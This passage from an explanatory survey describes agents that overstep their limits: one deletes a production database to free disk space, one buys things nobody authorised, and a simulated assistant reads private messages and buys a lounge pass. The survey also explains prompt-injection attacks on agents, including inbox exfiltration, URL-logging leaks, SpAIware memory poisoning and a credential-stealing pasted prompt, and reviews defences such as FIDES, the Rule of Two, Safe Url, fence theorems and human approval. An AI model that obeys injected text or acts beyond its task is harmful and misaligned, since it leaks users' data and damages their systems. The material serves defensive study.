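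By the FIDES paper's classification, a perfect model would complete about 56% of the banking tasks and 57% of the Slack tasks under these policies. With o1, FIDES came very close to both figures, though luck may have helped. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change the password if there has been a suspicious transaction. The agent saw the transaction amounts, which counted as trusted, took a large one to be suspicious, and changed the password without reading what the payment was for.

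Travel is the exception in the table. Many travel tasks use tools that may run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaks. The policies therefore rarely interfered, and hiding the text only made the tasks harder.

Kolluri and colleagues consider the comparison with an undefended agent unfair, because deployed products usually ask a person before taking a consequential action. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and is designed to ask less often.

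### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

FIDES needs a developer who can wrap every tool in code that labels its results. People who connect ready-made tools to an assistant usually can't do this, but they can choose which tools to combine. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned them never to give one agent all of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
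- a way to communicate with the outside world

To steal data, an attacker needs untrusted content that delivers the instruction, private data worth taking, and a way to send that data out. Email is one way, but loading an image from a website can also pass data to whoever runs the site, as can a link that the user clicks.

Users can assemble this combination without noticing. Willison's example is a GitHub connector that gave an agent access to public bug reports that anyone can write, the user's private code, and a tool for publishing proposed changes. In a later post, Willison recommends removing outside communication, since this usually reduces an agent's usefulness less than removing private data or untrusted content.

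Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this warning and on an older rule for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. The Chromium rule, which Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes, allows code to have at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's version allows an agent at most two of these properties in a session:

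- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

Changing state means altering something, such as a file, a booking or an account balance. If a task needs all of the properties at once, Meta requires supervision by a person or another reliable check.

Meta illustrates the rule with an assistant called Email-Bot. A spam email contains instructions to collect the contents of the user's inbox and send them to the attacker. The developer could remove [A] by letting Email-Bot read only emails from trusted senders, or remove [B] by running it in a test environment with no real data. The developer could restrict [C] by letting it write only to trusted recipients, or by having a person check each draft.

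Willison's warning covers only the theft of data, whereas Meta's rule also covers damage. Suppose the shop's agent could refund orders but had no access to anyone's private data. The lethal trifecta would be absent because the agent would have nothing to leak, but a forged notice could still cost the shop $40. The agent would have all three properties in Meta's rule, because it reads strangers' emails, has access to the payment service and moves money. The shop would therefore have to supervise its refunds.

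Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the wider scope but objected to Meta's diagram, which originally marked every pair of properties as "safe". Even without access to private data, an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] includes any sensitive system, so an agent without [B] can change only things that don't matter, such as files in a sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

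The rule is consistent on that reading, but its application then depends largely on what a developer considers sensitive. The newsroom's vending machine agent lost its stock through the price list, which its developers might easily have left out of [B].

Meta's rule also applies to a session, while Willison's warning is about the tools an agent has, so under Meta's rule an agent may move from one pair of properties to another as it works. In Meta's example, an agent first searches the web without access to internal systems, then permanently gives up outside communication before it opens them. This resembles tracking a single label for the whole conversation. A developer who withdraws tools after the first untrusted read can prove something about what the agent does afterwards. FIDES can label each field of an email separately and keep most tools available, but it takes far more work to set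 up.

None of these defences would have helped PocketOS, because both Meta's rule and the trusted-action policy let an agent take consequential actions if it has read nothing untrusted. Meta states that its rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

### Safe Url

An assistant that reads web pages can't give up outside communication entirely, because requesting a page sends a message to the site. A web address can contain data after the name of the site, and sites commonly log the addresses that visitors request. If an injected instruction gets an assistant to add a user's details to an address on the attacker's site and open it, the attacker can read the details in the site's log. The user may see nothing, since assistants often load images and previews in the background.

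OpenAI analyses such attacks in terms of sources and sinks. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, such as text on a web page. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link. ChatGPT has to read web pages, so that source remains. Safe Url checks the sink and is meant to detect when the assistant would pass something it learned in the conversation to a third party.

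According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), the company decided against relying on a list of trusted sites. Many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses, so a link that starts on a trusted site can end on an attacker's. A strict list would also produce many false alarms, and users who see too many warnings learn to click through them.

Before ChatGPT opens an address automatically, Safe Url instead checks whether OpenAI's crawler has already recorded that exact address. The crawler is a program that finds and records public web pages, and it has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If it has recorded the address, somebody published the address independently of this conversation, and it is unlikely to contain the user's private data. If it hasn't, ChatGPT either looks for another way to do the task or warns the user that the link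 may contain information from the conversation.

The check doesn't need labels because it doesn't try to trace what the model read or why it chose the link. It also produces some false alarms. A useful link to a car search may contain the user's city, and OpenAI says ChatGPT asks users to confirm every link to a site that has opted out of its catalogue.

OpenAI says that most known attacks of this kind on ChatGPT fail earlier because training leads the model to refuse. Safe Url handles cases where the model has been fooled. It also covers page visits and bookmarks in OpenAI's Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for longer investigations. It does not guarantee that a page is truthful or free of injected instructions.

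*OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, calls the check a significant improvement. The blog's author had reported the underlying weakness to OpenAI in 2023. The post adds that small amounts of information can still leak, and that the check works only if every OpenAI product uses it. An earlier version was missing from the company's Mac and iPhone apps. Anderson's requirement that a check run on every access applies here, and a firm with many products can easily fail to meet it.

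Anthropic similarly limits Claude's tool for fetching web pages to addresses that the user typed or that Claude's search tool returned. Until July 2026 the rule had an exception, which the researcher Ayush Paul used to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Willison reports that Anthropic has since removed it.

In June 2026, OpenAI began offering personal accounts Lockdown Mode, a stricter setting for people at higher risk. It limits outgoing requests that could carry private data, but users lose some features. Willison approves of it because the limits don't rely on a model's judgement, but he infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker. Lockdown Mode does not remove injected text, so an instruction hidden in an uploaded file can still make ChatGPT's answer wrong.

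## What can be proved about a limited agent

Once a tool is removed from an agent, no output of the model can make that tool run. Proving from this that the agent is secure requires a definition of "secure", and the older definitions poorly suit an agent whose job is to act on what strangers send it.

### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced the classical definition, noninterference, in 1982. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) explains it for two parties who share a computer. The first is noninterfering with the second if nothing the first does can influence what the second later sees.

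For an agent, the secrets are the user's data. The attacker writes the untrusted content and sees the messages that the agent sends out. It takes two runs to exhibit a leak, as Derrick, Dongol and colleagues (2025) note in *Relative Security*, because one run doesn't show whether the attacker would have seen the same thing with a different secret. Suppose the secret is s₁ in run r₁ and s₂ in run r₂. The agent leaks the pair (s₁, s₂) if

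inputs(r₁) = inputs(r₂) and seen(r₁) ≠ seen(r₂)

where "inputs" means what the attacker sent and "seen" means what the attacker observed. The inputs have to match, since otherwise the difference in what the attacker saw might come from the inputs and not from the secret. An agent satisfies noninterference if it leaks no pair at all.

Dongol gives the example of a calendar assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with the user's availability, whoever sends them. If the user is free on Tuesday in one run and busy in another, the same request gets different replies. The assistant's intended behavior therefore violates noninterference. To satisfy the definition, it would have to send the same reply whatever the calendar contained.

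Designers faced this problem long before language models. Rushby describes a device that encrypts messages before they enter a network. The network's switches need to read each message's header, so the headers have to bypass the encryption and reach the network in the clear. The usual remedy is declassification, in which a written policy lists what the system may release. Somebody would have to write such a policy for every task an agent performs. Dongol also objects that the policy describes what the agent may disclose, whereas the question about prompt injection is what an attack adds to that.

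A simpler rule, that an agent is insecure whenever its model follows an injected instruction, is also too strict. If an attacker's email includes an instruction to send the user's availability and the calendar assistant's model follows it, the attacker learns only what an ordinary meeting request would have revealed.

### Relative security

Relative security counts only the leaks that an injection adds. Derrick, Dongol and colleagues developed it to study Spectre, an attack on processors that save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early. They compared what a program leaks on such a processor with what it leaks on one that never guesses.

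Dongol applies the idea to agents that follow a plan. A trusted planner turns the user's request into a fixed list of steps before the agent reads any untrusted content. The model does the steps that need it, such as summarising an email, but it may obey instructions in what it has read and attempt tool calls that are not in the plan. A policy check examines every tool call and every read of untrusted content.

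The reference agent runs the same plan under the same policy check, but its model never obeys untrusted content. If leaks(X) is the set of all pairs of secrets that agent X leaks, the real agent is relatively secure when

leaks(real agent) ⊆ leaks(reference agent)

Both agents must start with the same user data, but the attacker may send them different emails. In Meeting Reply, Dongol's version of the calendar assistant, the injected email says "send your calendar". The reference agent would ignore this email because it is not a meeting request, but it would send the same calendar in response to a genuine request. Because the attacker may send the reference agent that request instead, the injection adds no leak and the agent passes.

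In Reset Code, the agent also has access to a password reset code left over from another task. The injected email asks for the code as well as the calendar. No email would make the reference agent send the code, so this agent fails. The model obeys the attacker in both examples, but only in Reset Code does the attacker get something that no email could have obtained from the reference agent.

The verdict on Meeting Reply covers only that one injected sentence. Reset Code shows that a different injection can cause a leak if the agent holds anything else worth stealing.

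The comparison also simplifies a privacy review. If a reviewer shows that the reference agent discloses at most the calendar, and the real agent is relatively secure, then the real agent also discloses at most the calendar. The reviewer can determine what the reference agent discloses without considering prompt injection.

The definition has a weakness, because it considers which secrets an attacker could tell apart with some email but not how much one email reveals. Suppose an agent's plan is to read a guess at a four-digit PIN and reply whether it is right. An attacker can tell any two PINs apart by guessing one of them, so the reference agent already leaks every pair. If an injection makes the real agent send the whole PIN, no new pair leaks and the agent passes, even though the attacker learns from one message what might otherwise take thousands of guesses. Dongol defines a stricter version,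 uniform relative security, which rules this out by fixing the reference agent's emails without regard to the secret.

### The fence theorem

In Dongol's example Leaky Summariser, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent's plan is to look up her private account number, read the email and show her a summary. The agent also has a tool, Fetch, that opens web pages. The email is from an attacker and tells the agent to open a page on the attacker's site, with the account number in the address. If the model follows this instruction, the attacker gets the number. The reference agent sends nothing to anyone, so the leak comes entirely from the injection.

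A fence is a policy check that withdraws tools when the agent reads untrusted content. In Fenced Summariser, the agent loses the Fetch tool when it reads the email. The model can still emit a Fetch call, but the call doesn't run. Alice gets her summary anyway because the plan never needed Fetch.

The fence theorem generalises this example. It states that an agent with a fence is relatively secure, whatever the plan and whichever texts the model treats as instructions, under these conditions:

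- The planner fixes the plan before the agent reads untrusted content, and trusted software runs it, so the model cannot skip or change a step.
- At the first untrusted read, the policy check withdraws every tool that an injection can call, and nothing later restores one.
- Each injection is a single tool call. It delays the plan's next step but does not change any data the plan uses.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. The call may contain any of the user's secrets, but the moment at which the model obeys cannot depend on a secret or on how the policy check answered an earlier call.
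- The attacker sees the content and order of the messages that get out, but not their timing, and sees no sign of denied calls.
- The run comes to an end. For an agent that runs in an endless loop, the theorem needs a further condition, that the model does not go on obeying injections forever.

The proof compares the real agent with the reference agent on the same emails. When the real agent emits an injected call, the policy check denies it, the attacker sees no effect, and the reference agent waits. When the real agent takes the next step of the plan, the reference agent takes it too. The attacker therefore receives the same messages from both. This result is stronger than relative security requires and also proves the uniform version, so the PIN trick does not work against a fence.

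Two of the conditions restrict what the model can do, so the theorem is narrower than an effect bound, which has to hold for every output. The fence does provide a simpler effect bound, which is that no withdrawn tool runs after the first untrusted read. That bound requires only correct code. The theorem adds that, under the listed conditions, withdrawing the tools is enough to stop injections from leaking anything new.

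The condition on withdrawn tools is also the one that most limits what the agent can do. If the plan has to send a reply after reading an email, the sending tool must stay available, and the theorem then covers only injections that don't call it. The online shop's agent reads a customer's email before it does anything else, so withdrawing the refund and email tools at that point would stop it from helping anyone. Willison described an attack on the GitHub connector in which the injected instruction came in a public bug report. Dongol proves that withdrawing the publishing tool at the first read would have stopped a simplified version of this attack. But the user had asked the agent to deal with the bug reports, which might have required proposing a change, and withdrawing the tool would have blocked that too.

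### Where the fence goes

The check in Fenced Summariser withdraws the Send tool as part of reading the email, before the email reaches the model. In three other examples, the plan has a separate step that locks the Send tool for the rest of the run, and the position of that step varies among them.

| Example | Order of the steps | What an injected message can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Late Fence | Read the email, read a secret, lock | The secret |
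| Middle Fence | Read the email, lock, read a secret | Data already in the agent's memory, for instance from an earlier session |
| Early Fence | Lock before reading the email | Nothing, because no injected message gets out |

Middle Fence may be unsafe even though the agent loses the tool before it reads the secret. The model can still follow the email's instructions before the agent loses the tool, when its memory may already contain something private.

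Programmers protect against Spectre by inserting a fence, an instruction that stops the processor from running later instructions speculatively. Derrick and colleagues recommend placing the fence as late as possible to keep the program fast. This works because the leak comes from a line already in the program, and the fence only has to precede that line. Limits on an agent need to take effect early instead, because an injection introduces its own leaking call, which the model may emit at any moment after it reads the injected text.

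Restoring a tool takes as much care as removing it. In Stale Loop, an agent handles one report after another, and each new report from the user restores the Send tool. When the second report arrives, the attacker's first email is still in the model's conversation, so the model can obey the email and send the report out. The agent is secure if it starts a new conversation for each report and regains the tool only then.

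Even a new conversation may contain untrusted content if the assistant has long-term memory. In SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT reported in 2024, a web page or document made the assistant save an instruction to its memory, which loaded into every later conversation. The instruction then made ChatGPT leak the user's messages by putting them in image addresses. In Dongol's model of the attack, a fence fails if it treats the memory as trusted. Treating the memory as untrusted restores the guarantee, but the agent then loses access to the fenced tools as soon as it loads its memory.

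The effect of a limit on the number of calls also depends on their order. In Budget Race, the agent may send one message per run, and an injected message carrying the reset code uses up that allowance, much as one could use up a user's approval. If the agent sends the planned message before reading anything untrusted, no allowance remains for an injected one.

### What the theorem leaves out

Relative security covers only leaks. It doesn't cover the $40 refund obtained from the shop with the forged notice, or the loss of PocketOS's database. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a user asks a coding agent to fix a full disk and the agent deletes the production database to free space. The agent can still be relatively secure, because no secret reaches anyone.

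Other definitions cover such harm. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) requires, among other things, that an agent's actions stay consistent with the user's objective. In one of its examples, an agent buying ingredients violates this requirement by making purchases the user never authorised, without any outside instruction. But the definition relies on an ideal judge that can always tell whether the agent has departed from the user's objective. Nobody has such a judge, so enforcing the requirement is harder than withdrawing a tool, which takes a few lines of code.

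The theorem also does not apply to most of the agents described so far, including the shop's, because their models choose each call as they go. Without a plan fixed in advance, there is no reference agent to compare them with. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives a different proof that covers some of these agents. It presents a small programming language in which every value carries a label, as in FIDES, and proves a form of noninterference for every program in that language, including programs that the model writes and runs during the task. A program can make exceptions only through an explicit command that marks an untrusted value as trusted, so a reviewer can find them.

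On AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs against an agent written in this language. The theorem covers every program in the language, so those two attacks presumably used a route that the agent's rules allowed. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning those checks on halves CaMeL's score.

An injection may also change stored data. In Poisoned Variable, the plan reads an email and sends the same text back to its writer. The injected instructions make no calls, but they overwrite the stored email with a secret, which the plan then sends to the attacker. The fence does not block this reply because the call belongs to the plan. Dongol proves that a fence is enough against injected programs if the system discards whatever those programs write and the fence covers reads as well as calls.

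Another gap is side channels, which reveal a secret through something other than the content of a message. If the attacker can time the agent's messages, Dongol's guarantee also requires that the user's secrets do not affect which steps the plan takes. Reading a page can also leak a secret. In Conditional Fetch, an injected program opens one of two pages on the attacker's server, depending on a secret, and the attacker can see which one in the server's log. Error messages can also leak a secret if the attacker can learn from them which calls the check refused.

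The theorem also does not show that the agent is useful. An agent whose policy check denies every call still passes, because the reference agent runs under the same check and loses the same abilities. For the same reason, removing a tool can turn a pass into a fail. Suppose the plan sends a report to an outsider, and an injection sends the same report by another route. The injection leaks nothing new as long as the planned message goes out. If the developer blocks the planned message, the injected one becomes a new leak, even though the agent now has fewer tools.

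### What machine checking adds

Dongol wrote the definitions and proofs, about 31,600 lines in total, in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code helped generate them, but readers don't have to trust Claude, because Isabelle checks the proofs. People still had to confirm that the formal definitions matched the ones in the paper.

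The checked results include verdicts on 25 example agents. Ten are secure, nine leak, and the verdict on the other six depends on a condition, such as whether the attacker can see refused calls. For six of the ten secure agents, including Meeting Reply, that verdict applies only to the particular injected emails in the example.

The nine leaks may be the more practical results. Each disproof supplies two secrets, one email and the difference an attacker would see, which a developer can use to test a real system. One conditional case concerns spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text and tells the model not to obey it. The agent is secure if the model respects the marks and leaks if it doesn't, and no proof about the surrounding software can show whether a real model will respect them.

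The same gap exists between any proof and a running system. seL4, the core of an operating system, has about 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof. Its developers proved that it keeps secrets confidential, but Spectre later violated that guarantee (Böhme, 2024, *Guarantees in Security*). The attack inferred secrets from small differences in timing, which the proof did not cover. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* now states that the confidentiality result holds only for channels in the model, and it advises anyone who doubts the proof to worry about its assumptions instead.

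Murray and van Oorschot (2018) explain in *BP* that a proof is about a formal model, so no attack on a real machine can make it false. Spectre therefore did not refute the proof. For the same reason, a proof cannot establish by itself that the machine is secure. They compare the assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy. A proof is still valuable because reviewers can check whether its assumptions hold instead of searching all the code for mistakes.

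CaMeL shows how easily the surrounding system can break a security guarantee. Its code for tracking secrets runs inside an ordinary loop that retries after the policy blocks an attempt. Garby and colleagues point out that whether an attempt is blocked can depend on a secret, so an attacker who can trigger enough retries could extract the secret one bit at a time. Their own proofs cover the program that calls the model, so less of the surrounding code is unverified.

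A firm that wants to rely on the fence theorem has to check Dongol's assumptions against its own software. The assumption that every call passes through the policy check fails if the agent also controls a browser that the check doesn't cover. A calendar doesn't count as a trusted source if outsiders can add invitations to it. Displaying an answer to the user must not load an image from the attacker's site. Progent's error messages help the agent finish legitimate work, but the theorem covers only a model that obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, which excludes one that reads an error message and changes its next attempt.

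## Human approval as a limit

Some tool calls are hard for any fixed rule to judge. The simulated bank's check blocked a payment to a genuine payee because the account number appeared only in the bill, although the user could have confirmed the payment quickly. Most agent products ask a person to decide such calls. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agent systems and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works. They argue that even a perfect model could not make all of these decisions, because some depend on facts that the user never wrote down.

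Human approval limits tool use by having a person do the policy check. The software holds a call until the person answers, and ordinary code can guarantee that no held call runs without approval. But the person can approve a harmful call, so the approval step has an error rate, as a model does, and its protection depends on how well the person reads and understands the request.

Suppose an employee of the online shop must approve every refund. An honest refund call and a fraudulent one look identical, so the employee can do better than the shop's code only by finding out something the call doesn't contain, for example by asking the customer for a photograph.

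### Approving a tool, a call or a piece of data

A person can approve a tool, which lets the agent call it with any arguments, or approve an exact call, with every argument fixed. A person can also endorse a piece of data, declaring untrusted content trusted so that the agent may act on it.

When a user approves a tool, the approval covers whatever the agent sends next. In Dongol's Tool Approval example, an injected message uses up the approval meant for the user's reply. After Alice approves her reply but before it goes out, an attacker's email can make the model send private data from the agent's memory that its plan never sends. The policy check allows this because it records only that Alice has approved one message, not what the message contains.

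In a second example, Call Approval, the check stores the exact text of the reply and allows only a message that matches it. The injected message doesn't match, so the check denies it, and Alice's reply goes out as planned. Dongol proves that this agent is relatively secure against injected messages if the model eventually stops obeying injections and the attacker cannot measure when messages arrive. An attacker who can measure this learns whether the private data is identical to the reply, because if it is, the message leaves one step early.

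NVIDIA similarly advises that users of coding agents should approve every instance of an action that would break the sandbox's isolation, such as opening a new network connection, because "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control." Approval of a tool can also go out of date. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that a tool hosted on someone else's server can change its behaviour after the user approves it.

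Endorsement asks the user for fewer, broader decisions. PRUDENTIA, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, uses it. Suppose a user asks the agent to complete a ten-item to-do list in an email, and each item needs a consequential tool call. The email is untrusted, so once the model has read it, each call needs separate approval. PRUDENTIA can instead ask the user to endorse the email before the model reads it. If the user agrees, the software changes the email's label to trusted, and the agent completes the list without asking again.

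When a user endorses an email listing ten tasks instead of approving each tool call, they trust that nothing in the email is malicious, including an eleventh instruction they may have overlooked. They also trust the model to carry out each task correctly, because they no longer see the individual calls. With the email marked as trusted, the agent could even send confidential data to a stranger. Ten separate approvals would have given the user ten chances to notice a wrong recipient. Endorsement is therefore safer for a short list from a colleague than for a long document that nobody will read closely.

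Text that a user pastes into the conversation gets this trust without any request for endorsement. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work. One of its steps was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repeats. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment, such as blocking the upload, would have stopped this.

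### What the person can see

A person can see the exact call and still not know what it will do. Approving a shell command that runs a script, for example, also approves whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of damage by agents, found that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had switched off the approval prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files, with some reports involving both problems.

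The harm may also depend on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. An injected instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

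The researchers tested four designs for such requests on 80 volunteers, 20 per design. Each volunteer judged six unsafe requests and six legitimate ones.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
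| The arguments, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, a reviewer using the last design would read a statement that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows. The difference in results between this design and the full log could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each design. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, which probably kept the volunteers more alert than someone who rarely sees an unsafe request.

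Some approval requests also take expertise to judge. Anthropic expects programmers, but not the office workers who use Claude Cowork, to understand a shell command that finds and deletes files. It therefore uses a fixed boundary to contain the code that Cowork writes, instead of relying on users to judge each command.

### Approval fatigue

People who answer many approval prompts pay less attention to each one. Anthropic noticed this approval fatigue within weeks of launching Claude Code, whose users approved about 93% of prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are safe. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but a plan gives them more to disagree with.

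An experiment provides more direct evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result to support its move to having a model review tool calls in place of the user. Even so, the decline over longer sessions is consistent with fatigue.

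Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had used a mode that skips them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. About half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules cover a whole programming language such as Python, so they permit almost anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because people may approve actions when they are tired or under pressure to deliver.

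Firm limits on what a model can do can reduce how often it asks the user for approval. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. That figure measures interruptions, not safety. Users might read the remaining prompts more carefully, but nobody has shown that they do.

One experiment suggests that people who must approve each of an AI model's actions may still let it exceed its task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action approved these seven 40.3% of the time.

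Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which sent most decisions back to them. These participants saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited extra people for this group later and "never" rules blocked some actions before they reached a prompt. Participants may also have welcomed some of the unrequested actions, since nearly everyone agreed to a call confirming the flight. But the result does not support the idea that fewer prompts automatically lead to more careful answers.

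For the most dangerous actions, NVIDIA recommends blocking the agent outright instead of asking the user for approval. For example, it recommends that agents be unable to change their own configuration files even if the user approves. A user who wants a change has to edit the file by hand, so approving a request out of fatigue can't remove the limit.

### Two measures of autonomy

Kolluri and colleagues argue that limits based on labels should get credit for the approvals they make unnecessary. They propose two measures, both taken on ordinary tasks with no attack. If v(r) is the number of times a person has to step in during run r, then

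load = the sum of v(r) over all successfully completed tasks

TCR@k = the share of all tasks completed with v(r) ≤ k

TCR stands for task completion rate. Suppose an agent attempts four tasks, fails one, and completes the other three with zero, one and four interventions. Its load is 5, its TCR@0 is 25%, and its TCR@1 is 50%. With unlimited interventions, its completion rate is 75%.

The researchers compared four agents on AgentDojo. The first asks a person about every consequential call. The second tracks labels and asks only when a call fails the policies. The third is FIDES, with the same option to ask. The fourth, PRUDENTIA, also tells the model the policies and makes it plan before it reads hidden text, so that it can avoid calls that would need approval. The model can read the text without asking for endorsement if no consequential call will follow. The table gives the average load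 for each agent.

| Model | Asks about every consequential call | Basic label tracking | FIDES | PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4 | 39.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 48.2 | 32.4 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 48.6 | 34.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 | 40.4 | 41.3 | 7.3 |

Basic label tracking reduced the load by a factor of up to 1.5 without changing which tasks the agent completed. The paper's headline figure for PRUDENTIA, up to 1.9 times fewer interventions than FIDES, comes from o4-mini. With GPT-5 the reduction was more than fivefold, but with GPT-4o PRUDENTIA needed three times as many interventions as FIDES. Part of that reversal arises because the load leaves out failed tasks, and with GPT-4o FIDES completed only 56% of tasks, against 61% for PRUDENTIA. An agent can lower its load by failing tasks, so the load means little without the completion rate.

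On WASP, a benchmark with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, PRUDENTIA needed no interventions. The agent that asked about every consequential action needed an average of between one and four per task, because it requested approval even for clicks and typing. The tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so PRUDENTIA never had to read what strangers had written.

### The cost of limits in a fair comparison

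Kolluri and colleagues object to the 34-point gap between FIDES and an undefended agent on GPT-4o because the two agents were tested under different conditions. FIDES had nobody to approve a blocked call, so its score was a TCR@0. The undefended agent's calls all ran, as if a person had approved each one, but its score did not count the effort of approving them.

Their results for o3-mini show how much this matters:

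| Interventions allowed per task | Asks about every consequential call | Basic label tracking | FIDES | PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 35.5% | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| At most one | 54.4% | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.1% |
| Unlimited | 62.5% | 62.5% | 64.3% | 69.8% |

FIDES completes more tasks than the first agent in every row when both are allowed the same number of interventions. It appears to score 12 points lower (50.1% against 62.5%) if it gets no interventions and the first agent gets an unlimited number.

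This argument applies to products that would otherwise ask a person. A quarter of Claude Code sessions start with prompts off. In those sessions the undefended agent already works without interruption, and it would complete fewer tasks under strict limits. Label checks replace approval only as a defence against attacks. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that the checks cannot detect when a model misreads its task, so a firm that relies on approval to catch ordinary mistakes still has to ask a person.

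The comparison also assumes that the person approves every legitimate call and stops every malicious one. This most favors the agent that asks for approval of every call, because its security depends entirely on the reviewer. If reviewers behaved like Anthropic's testers, most of whom approved a clearly dangerous command, that agent would be much less secure than the comparison assumes.

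## Harm that stays inside the limits

Suppose the online shop's code has no bugs and enforces every limit that suits its work, including the caps on refunds, lookups restricted to the sender's own orders, and a ban on emailing anyone else. The agent can still pay $40 to the customer with the intact lamp, or give an honest customer wrong advice about a bulb, while doing only what the shop permits.

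### The confused deputy

A program can do harm with rights it legitimately holds if someone else decides how it uses them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. The case involved a compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run.

Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operating system let it write anywhere in that directory. Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the debugging file. The user didn't have permission to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

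Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy. It had authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and could not tell the operating system which one it was using for a particular write. One possible fix was to make the compiler refuse to put debugging output in its own directory, but that would also have blocked people with a legitimate reason to store it there. Tymshare's engineers added a command that let a program declare which authority it was using, but some programs needed more than two authorities.

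Hardy's preferred remedy is a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. A user without access to the billing file has no capability for that file, and so cannot pass one to the compiler. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems differ fundamentally from ordinary access control. This fits Hardy's view that a list of who may use which file cannot replace capabilities.

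The shop's agent is in the same position as the compiler, because it can issue refunds on the shop's behalf and takes requests from customers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Any text a model reads may misdirect it, whereas the Tymshare user could misdirect the compiler only through a file name.

A token that gives access only to the sender's own orders works much like a capability, and it protects the shop's other customers. It doesn't stop the refund for the lamp, because every argument in that call is correct and only the claim that the lamp arrived broken is false.

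A lower cap would reduce the loss from each lie, but a cap below $40 would also block honest refunds for the same lamp. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* mentions an agent that offers a refund it shouldn't, and recommends clearer instructions and worked examples. These may help the model recognize a forged notice, but they don't help with a plausible lie, because nothing in the conversation shows what state the lamp is in. The shop could check the lamp itself by paying only after it has been returned, though the shop would then have to cover the postage or annoy honest customers.

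### Permitted emails that nobody should have sent

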